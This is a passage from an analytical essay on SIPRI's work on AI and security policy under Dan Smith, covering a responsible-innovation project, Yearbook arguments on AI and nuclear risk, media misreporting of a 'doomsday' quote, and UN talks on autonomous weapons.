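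Small companies and universities were much further behind. Small companies said that preventing misuse was rarely a top priority and that they had little or no staff for it, so they asked for checklists and simple ways to screen customers. At universities, review boards usually wait for researchers to come to them, and junior researchers often do not. Promotion committees reward publications but give no credit for time spent considering possible misuse.

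The recommendations follow from these problems. Professors should teach the subject in technical classes, and universities could consider it when they promote staff. AI companies should disclose more about how they assess risks and let approved outsiders test their models with the safety restrictions removed. Governments should support teaching, independent testing and small companies. International organizations should coordinate their work and pool testing resources for states that have none. Outside testing is among the most useful proposals because it would produce evidence that does not depend on companies' own claims.

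### Counting participants

The project held almost exactly the events its planners had promised. They had allowed for up to nine expert dialogues, two of them public, up to six roundtables with companies, and five workshops. SIPRI counted seven dialogues, two public panels, six company roundtables and five student workshops, as well as four roundtables with professors. The authors thanked more than 200 experts for sharing their knowledge. These figures are good evidence that the organizers did the work and consulted widely, but they don't measure whether anyone now builds or publishes AI differently.

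The European External Action Service wrote that planned surveys before and after the activities would demonstrate their "short- and long-term value". The final report contains no results from such surveys, though the organizers may have put some into their quarterly reports to the EU. Even good results would need careful interpretation, because SIPRI and UNODA selected students partly for their motivation, so many of them probably took the subject seriously before they arrived. A stronger test would be to ask the students two years later whether they had ever changed a design or held back code, and to compare their answers with those of applicants who did not get a place. It would also help to know how many universities teach from the handbook.

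SIPRI mostly learned how much the participants needed the training. It found that students and small companies had a superficial and uneven understanding of the risks, though it called this evidence anecdotal. Large AI companies changed their practices in these years, and most of the major ones published documents on how they manage risk. SIPRI attributed the industry's new interest to the arrival of generative AI, the elections of 2024 and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and did not claim it as an effect of its own project.

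### Whether voluntary measures are enough

A company that tests its model for another three months may lose customers to one that does not, so even people who want to be careful have a reason to hurry. Academic and civil society critics of self-regulation therefore want governments to set minimum requirements. At the project's own event at the UN in October 2024, Kerstin Vignard of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory argued for strong regulatory standards and questioned whether innovation is fragile or good in itself. Recent events support the critics. The success of ChatGPT reportedly led Google and Anthropic to release their own products sooner, and in 2025 Meta and YouTube loosened some restrictions after the political mood in the United States changed.

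Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink largely agreed, concluding that self-governance will not be sufficient and that governments need to coordinate internationally to ensure that everyone meets minimum standards. This was a shift from the 2022 plan, in which officials had called responsible innovation a "self-governance mechanism". The three defended responsible innovation as a first step that can begin without a treaty and helps with many kinds of risk. Regulation also needs people who know how to carry it out. The EU made its code of practice for general-purpose AI a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with its AI Act, reportedly in part because methods for assessing the risks were too immature to impose. Companies had also lobbied against legal requirements.

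This is a good argument for training developers now, but a weaker answer to the critics, because the paper's formal recommendations to states do not go as far as its conclusion. They include government support for education, testing and industry, but no requirements for companies that ignore the advice.

### The Governance of AI Programme and Smith

SIPRI set up a programme for this work at about the time the project began. SIPRI (2023) still described Boulanin as a senior researcher on emerging military and security technologies when the institute took part in a summit on military AI in The Hague on 16 February 2023. By the April launch he was a programme director, and his title became director of the Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme. SIPRI therefore probably formed the programme between those two dates. Its staff list shows four researchers working in the programme under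 Boulanin, including Palayer.

Smith was director at the time, and under SIPRI's rules as they stood in 2024, the director proposes new research activities to the board. He therefore probably supported the new programme and may have suggested it, but his name does not appear in the project's main documents. The launch announcement quotes Boulanin and Ovink, who are also the staff listed in UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*. In the final report, Boulanin and colleagues thanked the advisory board, ten colleagues and SIPRI's editors, but not Smith. By then, Karim Haggag had succeeded him as director.

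## How Smith put technology to policymakers, and what followed

Smith's introductory chapters to the SIPRI Yearbook are the best record of how he presented technology to governments. Each surveys a year in world politics, so it has limited space for new weapons alongside wars, hunger, climate change and the condition of the UN.

### Technology in the earlier Yearbooks

*International stability and human security in 2017*, Smith's chapter in the 2018 edition, covered arms control, tensions between major powers, human security and international institutions. It had no heading for new technology, although Smith raised the subject in that year's annual review. The chapter discussed weapons mostly in relation to treaties. In 2002, for example, the United States left a treaty limiting missile defences, and Russia then argued that American defences would weaken its ability to deter an attack. In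 2008 Russia reportedly began testing a cruise missile that another treaty banned. Smith thought nobody could prove that the defences had led to the missile, but he noted that Russia's complaints had been persistent and clear.

A year later, Smith (2019) gave a section of *International stability and human security in 2018* to missile defence and the US Space Force, which President Trump had announced in June 2018. States had agreed on no new rules for military activity in space since the Outer Space Treaty took effect in 1967. Russia and China had proposed a ban on placing weapons there, but the United States objected that nobody could verify it and that the draft left out anti-satellite weapons. Smith thought that expert talks could show what was possible, but that relations between the powers would have to change before states could make real progress.

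That was the 50th edition, and Smith ended it by considering how SIPRI's subjects had changed. He gave changes in "military technologies" as one reason the range had broadened. But none of the additions he named, such as climate change, human security, peacebuilding and gender, was a technology. His own research was also on other subjects. In 2023, for instance, he and Rod Schoonover published a SIPRI paper on ecological insecurity.

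### The arms race argument of 2025

Technology had a much larger part in Smith's last introduction. In *International stability, human security and the nuclear challenge*, Smith (2025) argued that a new nuclear arms race was "gearing up". The world had about 12,240 nuclear warheads at the start of 2025, down from some 64,000 in the mid-1980s. But the number available for use had begun to rise, with China and India together adding 108 in a year. Smith expected the new race to be more about quality than quantity, with states competing in cyberspace, in outer space and under the sea. It would be harder to know who was ahead, and the "old largely numerical formulas of arms control" would no longer be enough.

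New START, the 2010 treaty between Russia and the United States, uses a formula of this kind. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and was due to expire in February 2026. Smith cited the naval treaty of 1922 as a precedent. It allowed Britain and the United States about 500,000 tons of large warships each, Japan 300,000, and France and Italy about 200,000 each. Such limits work if the things counted are a fair measure of strength. Two countries with 1,550 warheads each are no longer equal if one can find the other's submarines, and negotiators have no unit in which to trade that advantage away.

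Submarines were one of Smith's main examples. Nuclear-armed states have assumed that submarines can hide in the ocean, so some missiles would always survive a surprise attack and the attacker could expect retaliation. Quantum sensors might make submarines easier to find. Missile defence could also weaken this deterrent, because a country with an effective shield would have less reason to fear retaliation. Its rivals would then invest in ways to get around the shield. Previous American governments had justified missile defence mainly by the threat from Iran and North Korea, but in January 2025 Trump ordered a system to stop any foreign aerial attack. Smith added that nobody had tested such defences in a real long-range attack, and that the bolder claims called for some caution.

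Counting warheads is still useful when arsenals are growing, and a treaty that limits them would slow the race even if it left out software. Smith did not deny this, and he wanted further reductions, which he thought only the United States, Russia and China could bring about. But three-way limits are difficult to balance, because the United States would not want to be outnumbered by the other two combined, and Russia and China would probably refuse to be counted as one side.

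### AI and the next Petrov

Smith gave AI one paragraph of the chapter, followed by a longer passage on accidental war. He thought AI's effect on nuclear risk depended mainly on its capacity to process huge amounts of data quickly. This could help arms control, because checking whether a state is keeping an agreement means going through a great deal of information. But better monitoring helps most with things that can be seen and counted, such as missile silos. It would strengthen treaties that limit numbers of weapons, which Smith considered insufficient, and would do much less to show what a rival's software can do.

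The same speed could be dangerous in a crisis. Smith saw no credible circumstances in which starting a nuclear war would be rational, so he worried about an unintended war caused by miscommunication, misunderstanding or a technical accident.

Smith's example was Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty in September 1983, a few weeks after Soviet air defences had shot down a Korean airliner. Petrov's screen showed five missiles coming from the United States. He did not fully trust the early warning software and thought it made no sense for the Americans to attack with only five, so he did not pass the warning on. If he had, his superiors might have retaliated, though Smith acknowledged that nobody can be certain. Smith asked whether future Petrovs would have "time and opportunity to decide", and whether they would have a place in the process at all.

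Besides time, Petrov needed a reason to doubt the machine, and he had one. Boulanin's work on automation bias suggests that an officer with ten minutes to spare might still relay a false alarm if the software had always been right before. Better software, however, might not have made the mistake. Petrov's case shows that human doubt can prevent a disaster, but one case is not enough to establish whether people or machines would make fewer errors overall.

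The chapter is an essay for general readers. Smith cited a Vox article and Wikipedia on Petrov, and *Popular Mechanics* on the submarine sensors. He relied on SIPRI's own studies from 2020 and 2024 for AI and nuclear risk.

Smith recommended hotlines, transparency, promises not to use nuclear weapons first, nuclear-weapon-free zones, better public understanding and more training for diplomats in nuclear arms control. These remedies were older than the technology. SIPRI's 2020 study had proposed that states agree on concrete limits to AI in nuclear forces, but Smith did not repeat the proposal. Hotlines and transparency would help with accidents of any origin, but readers who wanted advice specific to AI would have had to turn to the specialists.

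### From the studies to the headlines

In one sentence for the public, Smith cited the two SIPRI studies and wrote that AI had benefits but that its "careless adoption" could significantly increase nuclear risk. He kept the main warning of the 2020 study but left out the practical obstacles to adoption that Vladislav Chernavskikh had stressed in 2024.

SIPRI launched the Yearbook on 16 June 2025 with a press release, *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms*. Smith had written in his chapter that faster decisions brought "the risk" of an accidental war. The release changed this to "a higher risk" and left out the benefit to monitoring and the story of Petrov. It also quotes Smith as warning of a race "that carries much more risk and uncertainty", whereas he had written in the chapter that the new race's risks were "likely to be more diverse and more serious" than those of the last one.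 He may well have approved the new wording, but it is less cautious than what he had published.

SIPRI's specialists were more careful in a paper on military AI and nuclear escalation from the same month, writing only that pressure for faster reactions "may increase the risk of miscalculation and errors" (SIPRI, 2025).

News outlets covered the release differently. Tidey's (2025) Euronews article, *Era of nuclear disarmament 'coming to an end', SIPRI warns*, led with the number of warheads. *New study shows use of AI enhances nuclear conflict risk*, in the Indian outlet Northeast Herald, went further than SIPRI had. The Yearbook chapter was not a new study of AI, and Smith had warned about careless adoption and hurried decisions, not every use of AI.

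Smith gave a fuller account in an interview with the German broadcaster DW. In DW's *Risk of nuclear war grows amid new arms race* (2025), he said that the race would be "as much about the software as about the hardware". He also told the story of Petrov and asked who would play his part in a world of AI. He went beyond his chapter by calling for a red line against letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, and thought that probably all political and military leaders would agree.

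### The "doomsday" remark

Two days after the launch, the Indian press reported a more dramatic statement. According to NDTV's *AI For Nuclear Launch Decision Is "True Doomsday Scenario"* (2025), Smith said that if the decision to launch nuclear weapons were ever fully handed over to AI, "we'd be approaching true doomsday scenarios". Mukherjee (2025) reported the same remark for NewsX that day, and both outlets attributed it to the introduction to the Yearbook.

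The "doomsday" remark does not appear in the Yearbook's introduction or in SIPRI's press release. NDTV also quoted Smith, again citing the introduction, on "the warning signs of a new nuclear arms race", but that sentence is not in the chapter either. Both remarks probably came from an interview or a statement to a news agency, though neither outlet named one. The nearest statement with a clear source is the red line in the DW interview, which has the same meaning but a calmer tone. Smith may well have made the "doomsday" remark, but nobody should cite it as a finding of the Yearbook.

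The error changed the message as well as the reference. NDTV reported that SIPRI considered using AI to manage nuclear weapon systems a catastrophic risk, but Smith was talking about handing the launch decision entirely to AI. Few governments openly want to do that. SIPRI's researchers were more concerned with uses such as early warning, where a person could still make the final decision. An official who knew only the headline might conclude that promising to keep humans in charge of the launch would solve the problem.

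### Reaching officials directly

SIPRI also had ways to reach officials without the press, including briefings, events at the UN, expert dialogues and short films. On 16 and 17 June, apparently in 2025 and so at the same time as the Yearbook launch, SIPRI held a workshop on priorities for AI and nuclear weapons. The German Federal Foreign Office funded the project. Researchers from SIPRI's nuclear and AI programmes led the sessions with outside experts, and participants discussed how states are integrating AI into nuclear and conventional systems and how they might regulate it.

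A workshop of this kind leaves time for distinctions that get lost in a press release. In a March 2025 policy paper, for example, SIPRI (2025) said that states could adapt their existing initiatives on military AI to nuclear weapons, but that this would not be straightforward. It is harder to find out what officials did with such advice. Attendance and funding show that a ministry was interested, but not that it changed a policy.

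The Yearbook was another channel. SIPRI offered three chapters of the 2025 edition as free samples, including one on AI and international peace and security. A diplomat who wanted more than Smith's paragraph could read this specialist account in the same volume.

### Oberg's criticism and SIPRI's independence

SIPRI's closeness to governments helped its researchers get a hearing, but it drew criticism. In April 2025 the peace researcher Jan Oberg argued that SIPRI had moved from peace research to mainstream military security and that it depended on governments.

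The charge that SIPRI is not independent has a good deal of support, given who funds it and who appoints its board. SIPRI nevertheless presents itself as "the independent resource on global security". Smith described its independence mainly in terms of method. In 2019 he said that SIPRI had always been committed to peace and to facts, and that it goes where the facts lead. He also pointed out that it uses public sources and a transparent method. This helps safeguard the figures on arms and military spending, since outsiders can check them, but it does less to protect the choice of subjects, because a funder can influence which questions researchers ask without changing the answers.

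Smith was willing to criticize governments. In his 2025 chapter, he called the United States under Trump a "profoundly disaffected power", described Israel's offensive in Gaza as devastating, and wrote that Russia was waging a war of aggression. He also said that ostensible defenders of the international order applied double standards, and insisted that nuclear weapons do not provide security. But this was not a very hard test of his independence from SIPRI's funders, because the chapter does not discuss the defence policies of two of them, Sweden and Germany.

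Oberg's claim that SIPRI had moved away from peace research is harder to judge. The institute has studied military matters from the start. Its first director, Robert Neild, wanted the Yearbook to give a factual and balanced account of the arms race "and attempts to stop it". Under Smith, SIPRI also worked on climate change, food and peacebuilding, which are not mainstream military subjects. The criticism fits the AI work better. Much of that work is advice on how governments can develop, review and use military AI responsibly, and it assumes they will have it. A peace researcher in Oberg's tradition would ask more often whether they should. SIPRI's researchers could reply that governments are buying the technology anyway, and that ministries would be less likely to listen to an institute that rejected it outright.

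### SIPRI under Karim Haggag

Karim Haggag, an Egyptian diplomat, became director in September 2025. Löfven, the board's chair, had praised Smith for broadening the research agenda, and Haggag soon proposed to reconsider it. In the introduction to the 2026 Yearbook, SIPRI described its 60th anniversary as the moment for a "profound rethink" of its research. The new agenda was to address the sources of global disruption, ways to reduce the resulting insecurity, and new frameworks for peace once conditions allow. These broad questions leave open how much of the agenda will go to technology.

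SIPRI again put nuclear weapons first when it presented that Yearbook to the press. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), states were relying more on these weapons as instruments of national power while the risks of miscalculation and escalation were rising.

SIPRI's work on AI continued without a break. It published *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* by Alexander Blanchard and Netta Goussac in September 2025, and the report on governing AI and nuclear weapons in October. The October report covers command systems, AI-enabled conventional weapons and the credibility of a state's ability to retaliate, the last of which Smith had in mind when he wrote about submarines. Researchers must have begun most of this work while Smith was still director, so it is little evidence of Haggag's priorities.

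In February 2026, SIPRI published *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* by Goussac and Boulanin. Procurement is a practical subject for an institute that has spent a decade on weapon reviews. Before signing a contract, a ministry can require the supplier to hand over test results and explain how a system works, but it has much less bargaining power after the purchase. The subject also illustrates Oberg's complaint, since advice on buying military AI well mainly helps governments that have decided to buy it.

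### The UN talks

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that AI came up in many forums during 2025, both inside and outside the UN, and that discussions on autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York. By the end of that year, states had still not agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons, more than a decade after the first CCW meeting on the subject.

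The move to New York matters because the UN General Assembly can vote, whereas the CCW's members in Geneva work by consensus, which lets a single state block an agreement. In his 2025 chapter, Smith complained that the insistence on consensus "gives too much power to the stand-outs" and suggested that states could safely do without it on some issues, such as climate change. He did not extend the argument to autonomous weapons, and he thought nuclear reductions would need the agreement of the great powers.

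The treaty banning nuclear weapons shows what states can gain and lose by going ahead without those powers. A UN conference adopted it in July 2017 with the votes of 122 states, and 50 signed on the day it opened for signature. But the nuclear-armed states stayed out, and only six more states had signed by the end of that year. Smith wrote at the time that political weight, rather than philosophy, would settle the matter. A treaty on autonomous weapons adopted by vote would face a similar problem if the main producers refused to join, though it could still set a standard for other states.

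SIPRI's influence on official texts is easiest to see outside these negotiations, in the EU's decision to fund the project on civilian AI and in UNODA's handbook. But the decision awards a grant and the handbook is teaching material, and neither sets rules on weapons.
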